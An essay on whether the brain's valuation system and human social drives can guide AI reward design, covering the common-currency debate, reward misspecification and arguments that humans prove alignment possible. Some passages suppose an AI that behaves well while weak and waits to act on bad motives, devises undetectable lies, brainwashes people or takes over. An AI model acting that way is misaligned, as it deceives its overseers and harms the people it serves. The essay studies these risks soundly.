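# What the brain's valuation system can and cannot tell us about designing AI objectives

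## Reward, value and the question at issue

People and other animals constantly weigh unlike goods against one another, such as food and water, money and time, or their own comfort and a friend's. The brain regions and signals that seem to do this weighing make up the brain's valuation system. Designers of artificial agents face a related problem when they write a reward function, the rule that scores what happens to a learning agent. Some researchers look to brains for guidance on how to reward machines, because brains cope with very unlike goods and sometimes produce lasting concern for other people. How far facts about the brain can settle engineering questions remains open. A convenient test case is the use of a single scale of value. Engineers mostly reward their agents with one number, but neuroscientists still dispute whether the brain measures the worth of everything on one scale.

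### An agent with food and water

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which in the standard set-up is a single number that can be negative. The reward signals how good or bad the latest event was, and the agent learns to maximize its total reward over time.

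Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated a creature on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating ends its hunger for one step. After it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each later step, and it cannot eat while thirsty, so it cannot simply stay beside the food. The researchers gave it one point of "fitness" for every step without hunger and none for drinking, and they kept this fitness score separate from the reward that drove its learning.

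The reward function in this world is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Take the simplest candidate: 1 for any step without hunger, 0 for every other step. Drinking then earns nothing, yet it is the right thing for a thirsty creature to do, since it makes eating possible. Learned value accounts for that. It is the agent's estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation or an action. For a situation *s*, the quantity to estimate is

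V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards on the coming steps, E stands for the average over chance, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step from now counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. A thirsty creature beside the water is earning no reward, but its situation has a good deal of value.

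The creature's policy is its rule for choosing actions, such as "when thirsty, head for the water; otherwise head for the food". An agent can learn that policy by learning the value of each action and choosing the action with the highest value. Policy-gradient algorithms instead adjust the policy directly, without needing those values, by raising the probability of actions that led to more reward and lowering the probability of the rest.

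Singh and colleagues then searched through 3,240 reward functions for the one that produced the most fitness over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one differed from the fitness score, giving −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 0.5 for being neither, and 1.0 for being thirsty but fed. The small extra penalty for thirst contributed much to the creature's fitness, even though water added no fitness of its own. The size of the penalty mattered because rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive left the creature with plenty of water but too little food. The search stood in for evolution, which on this view has built certain rewards into animals because they helped ancestors reproduce. Similarly, the reward that best serves a designer's purpose may differ from the purpose itself.

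Reward and learned value can also differ. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gives a human example in *Reward Function Design*. An addictive drug would trigger plenty of innate reward, but many people refuse to try it because they foresee the addiction. In Byrnes's terms, their learned value has overruled their reward function. If that is right, a designer who fixes the reward function has not yet determined what the agent will pursue.

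### Value in the brain

Economists and neuroscientists use "value" in another sense, to mean subjective value, the worth of an option to a chooser. An observer infers it from choices. If someone will give up two apples for an orange but not three, the orange is worth between two and three apples to them. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that this is the worth of one item or event, so its counterpart in reinforcement learning is the reward R and not the long-run sum V. Subjective value, R and V are easy to confuse because they usually rise and fall together in a simple experiment.

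Most of this research involves two neighbouring regions at the front of the brain. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies just above the eye sockets, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) occupies the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes. Activity in these regions tracks the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. Even *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which questions the idea of a single scale, accepts this. Drawing on recordings from monkeys, *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* distinguishes OFC neurons whose firing follows the value of one option on offer, neurons that follow the value of the option the animal picks, and neurons that signal which good it picked.

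Dopamine neurons, deep in the midbrain, appear to carry a different quantity. Many of them seem to signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In the usual learning algorithm the error is

δ = R + γV(next situation) − V(present situation).

An animal that finds food exactly where it expected has a prediction error near zero. If it unexpectedly finds water in an unfamiliar corner, the error is positive, and the learning rule raises the value of the steps that led there. The prediction error is distinct from the reward. Dopamine neurons receive reward-related information from many parts of the brain, and the textbooks' single number R may correspond only to the net effect of all those inputs, so experimenters may not find one neuron that carries it.

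### Two claims about one number

The common-currency hypothesis is that the brain puts the worth of all goods on one numerical scale and compares them there. The scale must record how much more an orange is worth than an apple, not only that the orange ranks higher. *Under construction*, an article on the frontal lobes' part in choice, illustrates the idea with a customer at a baker's display case, who might reduce each cake's qualities to a single number and choose the cake with the highest. The hypothesis claims that neurons implement this scale, which is a stronger claim than that the scale is a useful description of what customers do. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, the most recent full defence, says explicitly that this is an empirical claim about mechanism and could turn out to be false.

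In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, a single number received at each step. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count this hypothesis among the assumptions that have shaped their field.

The resemblance is plain. In both cases food, water, safety and company all end up as quantities of one thing, and a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. People slide from one to the other without much friction. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, reports a 2023 public discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas that took up how well the hypothesis captures human behaviour, as though it were a theory of psychology. (Both speakers did keep reward apart from pleasure: an athlete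 in painful training may be on the way to a large reward.)

The reward hypothesis is about which goals a sum of rewards can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by treating a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories and asking what conditions those preferences must meet for a sum of rewards to reproduce them. The answer doesn't depend on how brains work. If experiments showed that people choose their lunch by rules of thumb, without using a common scale, a sum of rewards could still express every goal it could before. And brains might still compare lunches on a single scale even if mathematicians found a goal that no sum of rewards can capture.

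The number also applies to different things in the two claims. Subjective value belongs to an option that a chooser is considering, whereas reward arrives after the event and drives learning. The goals may also belong to someone other than the agent. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent that has its own preferences from one meant to serve a designer's preferences. Neuroscience studies the first case, while a designer choosing a reward faces the second.

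Sripada narrows the gap by broadening the common-currency hypothesis. An agent that learns rock-paper-scissors by policy gradient can end up playing each move a third of the time without using any values to choose its moves. But reward totals shaped its habits during learning, and Sripada counts those totals as a common currency that operates in the learning phase. Under that definition, every agent that learns from scalar reward has a common currency, so the label no longer distinguishes one way of choosing from another. Experiments can test only the narrower reading, that the brain compares options on a shared scale at the moment of choice. Hayden and Niv reject that reading as an account of most choices.

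### What a designer decides

Reward specification is deciding what an artificial agent should earn reward for, and in what form. The obvious part is choosing which events earn reward, and designers get even this wrong in tiny worlds. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 expert practitioners a version of the food-and-water grid and asked them to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function to train the best agent they could. The study found that 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy departed from the task. They tended to grade each situation by how good it looked, but the algorithm adds the grades up. If a designer awards 0.5 for each step on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty, to encourage drinking, an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects nearly 100 over a 200-step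 episode without eating.

A designer also decides whether to add the objectives together. With scalar reward, the formula might be

r = w₁ × food + w₂ × water,

and the ratio of the two weights fixes how much water makes up for a missing unit of food. Vector reward reports the pair (food, water) and leaves the numbers apart. This postpones the trade-off without removing it. When the food lies east and the water west, the agent can walk only one way, and some further rule, or some person, has to determine which objective gives ground.

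A hard limit is a condition that no amount of other reward can override, such as never entering a certain square. A large penalty in a summed reward works differently, because a larger gain can outweigh it. If entering the square loses an agent 100 points but gains it 101, the agent will enter. People do something similar to applying a hard limit when they use a heuristic called elimination by aspects, in which they reject every option that lacks an essential feature before considering its other features.

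The designer may also want a level at which more stops being better. For example, an animal can drink too little or too much water. A single number can represent this. If *h* is the agent's hydration and *h\** the ideal level, a reward of −(h − h\*)² peaks at the ideal and falls on both sides. Sripada likewise argues that a set-point for hydration is compatible with a common currency in the brain. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. As the animals consumed more, the two rewards lost value at different rates, and responses in the OFC reflected the difference. Diminishing appetite is therefore not evidence against a single scale, and a designer can make an objective level off without using vector reward.

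### What people conclude from brains

The premise of an existence-proof argument is that brains achieve something, and the conclusion is that an artificial system can achieve it too. Some versions add a much stronger conclusion, that designers should build the system in a similar way.

The most modest conclusion is that a suitable reward function is possible. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes writes that human social instincts seem to be "an existence proof" that some reward function leads to agents that are not ruthless. On this account, the brain's reward function is the set of innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, including drives towards sympathy and approval. One working case is enough to support the conclusion, but knowing that a suitable reward function exists does not tell us how to write it. Social instincts are not guaranteed even in humans. In *Two subsystems*,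 part of an introductory series on brain-like AI, Byrnes observes that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual ones, and does not expect advanced AI to have such instincts by default. Someone would first have to discover how they work and then persuade developers to include them.

A stronger claim is that the brain is a good place to look for ideas about designing AI rewards. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* proposes that an explanation of how the human reward function produces compassion and respect for norms, when it does, might serve as a "jumping-off point" for the rewards of artificial agents. Whether research effort should go there depends on how studying the brain compares with experimenting on artificial agents. The brain may well contain the answer in a form so hard to read that we would find it sooner through those experiments.

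The strongest kind of conclusion is *build it this way*, and *Two subsystems* gives a clear example from vision. The brain processes visual input both in the visual cortex, which learns its categories from experience, and in the superior colliculus, an older structure that feeds hard-wired reactions. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, without having to learn to. Byrnes argues that the genome could not attach that reaction to the visual cortex because nothing fixes in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent dark shapes. Byrnes would therefore give an artificial agent two sensory systems as well. This advice rests on the explanation of why the brain has this arrangement and on the assumption that the engineer faces the same obstacle as the genome. An engineer who could inspect a network after training and attach the reaction then might not face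 that obstacle.

Such an assumption is a bridge premise, meaning an additional belief needed to get from a fact about brains to advice about design. Either side of the common-currency dispute can be used to support such advice. If the brain compares all goods on one scale, one might argue that an agent should have scalar reward; if it does not, one might argue that designers should keep the objectives separate. Both inferences need the premise that the form in which a brain compares options when it chooses is also the right form for the signal that trains a machine.

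## The argument that humans prove alignment possible

Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what people want of it, even when nobody is checking. Proponents of studying humans for this purpose point out that people are the only generally intelligent agents we know of, and that some of them care about others for the others' own sake. Something physical must produce that concern, so there is an explanation to find. Suppose visitors from another planet left behind several billion machines they had trained by trial and error, using crude rewards such as the taste of sugar, and many of these machines looked after one another. Engineers would want to know how the machines worked before spending years on theories of ideal agents. Proponents think we are in much the same position with humans, and that alignment researchers have mostly neglected the evidence.

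Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that if humans can bring about a good future, then AIs that resemble them closely enough probably can too. If humans can't, the future will be bad whatever anyone builds. Planning for that second case gains nothing, so a planner may as well assume the first.

The dilemma implies that the human-like route has some chance of success if any route does, but not that its chance is better than the others'. It also concerns a whole population of humans, who are restrained by courts, rivals and elections, whereas the AI might be a single system that no one can restrain. The argument also depends heavily on what counts as "closely enough". Byrnes points out that some people are helping with the problem while others are making it worse, so designers would need to know what makes adults turn out so differently.

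### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reasoning reaches the three conclusions introduced earlier, at steps 4, 6 and 8.

1. Some people are generally intelligent and have lasting concern for others.
2. A physical process produces that concern, in which innate drives shape what a brain learns from experience.
3. Engineers could give an artificial agent a process that is similar in every respect that matters.
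4. So an artificial agent could be generally intelligent and have lasting concern for people.
5. Researchers can learn enough about the human process, and soon enough, for the knowledge to be useful.
6. So the brain is a good place to look for ideas about reward.
7. No other design would serve people better.
8. So designers should build the agent the way the brain works.

Hardly anyone defends step 8 for the reward function as a whole, and step 6 is the more common aim. Byrnes warns against slavishly copying human instincts, because they include spite and status-seeking, and would be surprised if imitating biology turned out to be the best plan.

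Adam Marblestone defends step 6 in *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in *Asterisk*. He has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. In his view, AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have barely explored what a system's training signals should be. He adopts Byrnes's division of the brain into a subsystem that learns and a mostly innate one that steers it. This division raises the question of how an innate reaction attaches to an idea that the brain had to learn. For example, a researcher who blunders in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed, yet the genome cannot have equipped the hypothalamus with the concept of a scientist.

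Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning part of the brain and learns to predict one innate signal, such as oncoming laughter or goosebumps. Inputs that improve the prediction stay connected, and the others weaken. A baby laughs when someone tickles it because tickling combines a hint of danger with general safety. Over the years, the laughter assessor learns to recognize more abstract combinations of danger and safety, including social ones, so the same reflex comes to respond to jokes. Shame and pride would work similarly.

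There is some evidence for elaborate internal rewards. In young songbirds, certain dopamine neurons respond to how well a note matches the song the bird memorised from its tutor, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. None of this shows that such circuits produce human kindness. Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated and expects testing them to take very large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years, which is a problem for step 5. He also concedes that the theory will have little relevance to AI safety if large language models can become generally intelligent without learning continually as brains do.

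In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, Patrick Mineault applies the same kind of reasoning to other abilities. An image classifier correctly labelled a photograph of Mineault's dog as a chihuahua, but after someone added noise too faint for a person to see, the classifier confidently labelled the dog a microwave. People cope with this sort of disturbance, and they also understand what a speaker means by an ambiguous instruction and balance several rewards at once. If neuroscientists worked out how the brain does these things, engineers might build the same abilities into AI. Mineault doesn't think they need to copy the whole brain, and admits that scientists understand many of the relevant abilities poorly. Mineault also leaves open how we balance competing rewards to keep the body in equilibrium, which is close to the question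 of whether the brain uses a common currency.

### What the human example covers

An existence proof establishes a property only under the conditions in which someone has observed it. The noise in the photograph of the dog was designed to fool an artificial network. Nobody has had the same access to a living brain as to such a network, so the evidence that people are robust comes from ordinary scenes and from attacks designed for machines. That evidence doesn't show how people would fare against an attack designed for them.

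The same goes for kindness. Human history shows that people's innate drives and the conditions of their lives together sometimes produce lasting concern for others. An AI designer will be working with somewhat different drives and very different conditions, and wants to know whether those will produce such concern reliably. Step 3 of the argument amounts to the claim that these differences don't matter.

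Humans acquire their concern for others with human intelligence, in a human body, over a long childhood in a human culture, and then live among people roughly as powerful as themselves. These conditions might matter a good deal. Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* contrasts two ways of arguing that an AI with human-like drives would be safe. The first is that if the AI fell inside the human range in every respect, we could expect it to behave as people do. Byrnes is sure that it won't, because its life will be different and neuroscientists will probably reconstruct the social drives only in part, perhaps the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of the behaviour. The second argument requires designers to understand exactly how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which Byrnes says would take a "yet-to-be-written" textbook.

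Both innate drives and upbringing seem necessary for human values. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families from birth, but the animals did not develop humanlike attachments, and some seriously injured people. This counts against the popular suggestion that we could simply bring up an AI kindly. Upbringing matters too, since the usual drives can fail in severely neglected children, and people from different cultures arrive at systematically different ideas of a good life. Designers can choose an AI's early training, but if it keeps learning, they cannot choose the world in which it will later learn. Its behavior may then change, as when grown children move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better than the ones they learned at home.

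The word "sometimes" further limits the argument, because a designer needs a method that works nearly every time. Some proponents treat this variation as evidence in their favor. Halving a group of 1,024 people ten times is enough to single out the most caring person, who may be far more caring than the average. If so little selection makes so much difference, they argue, the process that forms people's values must have settings that an engineer could push further. That is a fair reason to study the process. But the most caring people earned their reputation under human conditions, and pushing the settings beyond anything seen in a person means leaving those conditions.

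### Kludges, selection and aircraft

Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that kindness was one of many possible solutions to our ancestors' problems. An animal might instead cooperate without being kind, for example by keeping a strict account of favours owed. He thinks the version of kindness humans ended up with is intricate and depended heavily on the details of the ancestral environment and the constraints of the human mind, including a limited supply of calories. A simpler version of the objection is that AI will never undergo the selection that gave us empathy, so we have no reason to expect empathy in it.

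The usual reply is that aircraft did not evolve either. Evolution explains why birds have wings, but the wings work by aerodynamics, which engineers could use without breeding anything. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds roll to one side by changing the angle of their wing tips, and the brothers looked for a mechanical way to get the same effect. Aircraft built on the same principles lift far more than any bird can. Similarly, selection explains why people have a learning process that often leads to empathy, but an engineer who understood the process could reproduce it without repeating the selection.

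The reply answers the simpler objection but is weaker against Soares, who can accept that kindness has a mechanism and still doubt that the mechanism has a core as general as lift. If the mechanism is instead made of many parts that depend on one another, a partial copy could fail completely. Alignment is also harder to test than flight. A bad wing fails visibly when tested, but an AI that behaves well while it is weak could either have good motives or be waiting until it is stronger to act on bad ones.

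One of Byrnes's own proposals has this problem. He suspects that his scrupulous honesty grew out of an innate dislike of confusion and an unrelated wish for other people's approval, which interact through mental "cross-talk" that he does not fully understand. Someone who knew a great deal about algorithms and nothing about people would never design an honest machine that way. Byrnes imagines a pessimist who finds the scheme terrifying and can't believe it would remain stable after radical changes in technology or power. His imagined optimist replies that nobody would have thought of it without the human example, and that it may look convoluted only because we lack the right theory. A better theory might show that it is one case of something simple, and then help us find better ones.

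I don't think either view settles the matter, but they bear on different conclusions. The claim that a caring artificial agent is possible still holds, because an intricate mechanism is still a mechanism. The recommendation to study brains also holds, provided that researchers can untangle enough of the mechanism to use it. The advice to copy the brain is much weaker, because transplanting a piece is riskier when the original is more intricate and interdependent.

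### Ten times the resources

Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person's motives might not stay trustworthy with far more computing power, because people's limits may be part of what keeps their morals stable. Someone with a modest memory and a short life has to rely on habits and shared rules, and considers only a few plans. With ten times the resources, the same person would find many more options, some of them very strange. Two people who agree about everything in daily life might disagree strongly about the strange ones.

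One answer is to look at people who already have unusual abilities. Brilliant inventors do not seem to have worse motives than anyone else, and few of us expect that a better memory and more time to think would make us malicious. *Two paths forward* considers an AI with ten times as many virtual neurons as a human brain could hold, and Byrnes finds no obvious connection between intelligence and good character among people. His examples of brilliant people include the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was thoroughly decent as far as he can tell, and the physicist William Shockley, of whom he has a low opinion. He would hesitate to extrapolate even a clear trend far beyond the human range.

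That caution seems right to me, and it applies to the reassuring examples as much as to the worrying ones. The gap in ability between an ordinary person and Noether is small compared with the gap between Noether and the imagined AI. So the human example supports the possibility of a caring agent at about human ability, but above that level it is an analogy rather than an existence proof. Brain research is still useful, because an account of how learning changes motives would help predict what happens as ability grows. A finished copy of the human reward system would not by itself provide that prediction.

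### Honesty when nobody can catch you

The condition Byrnes has worried about most is equality of power. His worry concerns Approval Reward, a proposed innate drive that he describes in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. It acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. Each feels good when the other seems pleased and bad when the other seems displeased. Over time, this makes people want others to like them and what they do. Byrnes thinks it also gives rise to pride, a self-image and respect for social norms, which can guide people when they are alone.

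In the *Notes*, Byrnes argues with himself over whether those effects would survive in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. His pessimistic side suspects that approval-seeking keeps people cooperative because they have comparable power and can shame one another. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone finding out, and this deters him because it could happen, however unlikely it is. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody could discover, so nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

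The optimist answers that approval-seeking also produces desires that don't aim at any outcome. Some people try to behave as a cartoon character would admire. They have no reason to manipulate the character into admiring them, since the character doesn't exist. Similarly, an agent could take pride in being honest without scheming to be thought honest.

The pessimist replies that this kind of pride may need regular reinforcement, because people often become unstable or behave badly when they have no social contact or hold unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great though not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if humans do need occasional contact with people who could expose them, that need may depend on a feature of the brain that AI designers could adjust.

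The pessimist doubts this argument because it is unclear when an agent's gut reactions should stop adjusting. If a system labels actions as honest or dishonest and the agent's reactions keep adjusting to the labels, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant, and the agent will follow the labels. If the reactions stop adjusting, the agent will still learn about the world, its concepts will shift, and the old reactions will gradually lose their meaning. On this view, humans stay on course because real encounters keep correcting them. Byrnes has no solution, but he notes that human societies face the same problem and mostly keep adjusting.

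The optimist's best point is that Byrnes, in the original example, seems to care about living up to his picture of himself as honest and correct. He worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who would hardly mind, yet he happily disagrees with people in public when he is confident that he is right, knowing that they will think less of him. If fear of disapproval were driving him, he would worry more about the disagreement than the lie. Fear of exposure would in any case be a poor substitute for kindness, since a ruthless agent that feared exposure would wait until it had a very good plan.

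Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but that they arise only in certain set-ups. The evidence on either side is thin, consisting largely of the introspection of one man who describes himself as more neurotic than most, and the example of a politician who faced some checks. More familiar cases are mixed. Parents care for infants who could never punish them, and Marblestone mentions the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's hope that maternal instinct, which lets a baby strongly influence a far more powerful mother, is a good sign for AI. But parents also answer to relatives, neighbours and courts. Some people give up meat for the sake of animals that have no power over them, but most people eat meat.

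Humans show that an agent can care for much weaker beings, but not that it would keep doing so if it had no equals, because no human has been in that position. This objection strengthens the case for research, since the two sides disagree about a mechanism that neuroscientists could in principle investigate. It is the strongest objection to copying the brain's valuation system, because a designer who installed ordinary human approval-seeking might also install its dependence on other people's vigilance.

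### Safety without human motives

The human example does not support the remaining premise, that no other design would serve people better, because the premise compares designs and humans are only one design. Byrnes recognises this in *Two paths forward*. He describes an alternative in which designers aim an AI directly at a chosen goal. He notes that nature offers no existence proof for this approach, but still recommends working on it alongside human-like drives because no one knows whether either is feasible.

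In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether safety requires human-like motives. Human-like motives would matter a great deal if we meant to hand the whole future to an AI and let it pursue its goals without limit. Even small flaws in its motives could then be disastrous, and human motives have flaws too. Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such an AI could reject certain actions in themselves, like a person who won't tell a lie today even though refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. Its reasons for refusing could be alien to us, as long as it refused in the situations it actually met. Similarly, many image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes that no human would make.

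Carlsmith also sees a way for AI to become partly human-like without copying any innate drives. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. Having a concept of honesty does not make a model honest, but further training can build on it. Evolution could not aim our ancestors at spreading their genes in this way, because they had no concept of doing so.

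Relying on refusals has a well-known problem. An AI pursuing a distant goal may find one route forbidden and look for the nearest harmful route that nobody thought to forbid. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but notes that the same problem would arise for an AI with nearly ideal human ethics if it had countless easy ways to take over. His remedy includes limiting the AI's options, which does not depend on how human its motives are.

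This doesn't rule out a caring agent, but it gives designers good reason not to treat the brain as a blueprint. Human-like motives do offer some predictability. Carlsmith accepts that alien motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in systems smarter than we are. Byrnes likewise values human templates because designers can draw on their experience of people when they look for ways a plan might fail. That experience is most useful for an AI of roughly human ability living among equals, and much less useful for one that could overpower everybody.

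## From how a brain works to what an agent should be given

Even if neuroscientists agreed that the brain compares all goods on one scale, a designer would still have to decide whether an artificial agent should do the same. David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Advice on reward design often omits this explanation too. Concluding that designers should build X because brains do X requires a further premise about what X is good for, and for whom.

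### What it is good for, and for whom

Thirst is good for an animal because the animal would die without water. A similar drive would keep a delivery robot close to its charger, which is good for the robot's owner only if the parcels still arrive. Innate drives helped our ancestors reproduce, but an artificial agent should serve the people who use it, so a designer can't rely on biology to decide whom the agent's drives should benefit.

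A bridge premise can also hold for one part of a job and fail for another. Suppose a single scale is good for making quick and consistent trade-offs. A hospital that automates its appointments may want such trade-offs between waiting time and travel, so that an hour less travel can make up for two more days of waiting. It does not want the scheduler to trade either against a patient's consent. The fact about brains would then give the hospital a reason to put waiting and travel on a common scale, but no reason to include consent.

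The vision scientist David Marr offered a way to see where such a premise is missing. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The first is the task, which for a cash register is adding up prices. Addition suits the purpose because the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods. The second is the procedure, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The third is the hardware that executes the procedure, such as gears or transistors.

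The creature in the food-and-water grid has the task of avoiding hunger. It might choose by comparing values or by following a policy it learned directly, and neurons or computer code could implement either procedure. The common-currency hypothesis is about the procedure and the neurons that implement it, while a reward function mainly sets the task.

An example from Hayden and Niv shows how little a learning procedure reveals about the reward. In an actor–critic algorithm, one module (the critic) estimates how good each situation is, and another (the actor) strengthens the actions that turn out better than estimated. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the actor's weights for them may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. Nobody could tell from these weights that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third. Yet the reward was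 always a single number, and an agent that learned a value for each action could train on the same drops. A designer who knew which kind of agent a brain resembles still wouldn't know how many drops to give for each action.

The levels do interact. The thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' simulation was useful because it helped the creature learn within its lifetime. A designer who understands how an agent learns can therefore choose better rewards for it. But the designer needs to understand how the artificial agent learns, which may be quite different from how a brain does.

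### The case for mindless economics

Economists have similarly argued over whether facts about neurons bear on their models. Many of these models assume that people maximise utility, a number representing how much they want each option. In 1953 Milton Friedman compared economic agents to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had calculated the geometry but doesn't need to know any. On this view, a model describes which choices people make, and it can be right even if no brain computes utility. Neuroeconomists, who study the brain processes behind choice, have generally assumed that brains do compute utility, and have looked for the neurons that do so.

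The economic theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the older view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), written several years before it was published. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they say that economists have long taken inspiration from psychology, whereas neuroeconomists use brain data directly as grounds for rejecting economic models.

Slides for a related talk, *The idea of neuroeconomics*, put two statements about risk aversion side by side. In the first, Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec, who made the optimistic case for the new field in *Neuroeconomics* (2004), trace much risk-averse behaviour to fear and the amygdala. In the second, from a finance textbook, a person is risk averse if their utility curve is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. A brain scan can't contradict the textbook, because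 economists infer that curve from choices.

Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, puts the sceptics' reasoning into symbols. A person's purchases *y* depend on conditions that economists observe, such as prices, taxes and income (*x*), and on a great deal that they don't (ω):

y = f(x, ω).

Neuroeconomists break *f* into two steps. The conditions produce neural activity, z = Z(x, ω), and the activity and the conditions together produce the purchases, y = Y(z, x, ω). Suppose two laboratories disagree about Z and Y. If their accounts imply the same *f*, the disagreement doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how a sales tax will affect spending. If their accounts imply different effects of the tax, that person can look at what happened to spending when taxes changed, without scanning anyone's brain.

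Colin Camerer replies in *The case for mindful economics* that part of the case for mindless economics is only a definition, which limits economics to data on choices. He also points out that theorists often have more models than choice data can tell apart. About a dozen theories explain why people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, and brain data might narrow them down. In one experiment, Camerer and others found that people with less aversion to unknown odds had less activity in the OFC. They extrapolated to patients with no activity there because of brain damage, and got a value of 0.85 for the parameter that measures this attitude. The value later estimated from the patients' choices was 0.82. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, add that Gul and Pesendorfer choose arbitrarily which facts about mental processing to dismiss.

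The sceptics' argument is stronger for artificial agents than for shoppers. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every situation, users have no reason to care which is more like the brain's. If they lead to different behaviour, engineers can run an agent with each one many times and compare the results, whereas economists can't test a tax this way. Brain data might be most useful for situations that nobody can safely test, such as when an agent has far more power than its overseers.

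Bernheim considers the corresponding problem in economics, which is to predict the effects of a policy that no one has tried. Someone who knew a computer's whole program could predict its choices in any conditions. Neuroscientists have, at best, a few of the brain's subroutines, which aren't enough for such predictions because a normally inactive part of the program might control choices in unfamiliar conditions.

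A designer must also do more than predict, since choosing a reward means judging what would be good. Bernheim doubts that neural activity can define what is good for a person. He imagines a malevolent authority that exploits everyone after secretly wiring them to machines that reproduce the neural activity of a delightful life. Almost nobody would welcome that, he argues, so well-being must involve more than neural impulses.

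Researchers call some brain activity pleasurable only because people choose the things that produce it or report pleasure when it occurs. The validity of a neural measure of well-being therefore depends on those choices and reports. The measure might help correct for noise in them, but it is not independent evidence of what people's lives should contain.

### Which quantity the signal is

Even if a brain signal did track what is good for someone, a designer would need to know whether it was reward or learned value. In Bernheim's example, the signal is higher with option A today and with option B tomorrow. If each day's signal covers only that day, comparing the options means adding up the days somehow. If today's signal already includes tomorrow's prospects, adding would count tomorrow twice.

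The signals in the OFC and vmPFC may represent subjective value or learned value. Researchers dispute which, and Hayden and Niv doubt that the signals represent value at all. The responses often occur when a person sees an offer, before receiving anything, and they depend on what the person has learned. For example, activity in these regions tracks amounts of money, which people have to learn to value.

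A designer has to write an agent's reward function. The proposed counterpart in animals is the set of innate drives, which Byrnes locates mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures beneath the cortex. Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain has a reward function in this sense. A study of the OFC could correctly explain how people compare an orange with an apple without explaining why either is rewarding. A designer who used the OFC's signal to reward an agent would be using a value signal where a reward signal is needed.

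### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine what happens when a designer makes that substitution, even slightly. Their opening example is Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, and an assistant that mistakes her means for her end will cook her more vegetables even though she dislikes them.

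In their formal version, *r* is the true reward, V\* is the value of each situation to an agent that acts as well as possible, and r̂ is the reward the designer actually uses. Apart from a change of scale and an added constant, which make no difference to the best policy,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*,

where β is the share of value that has leaked into the reward.

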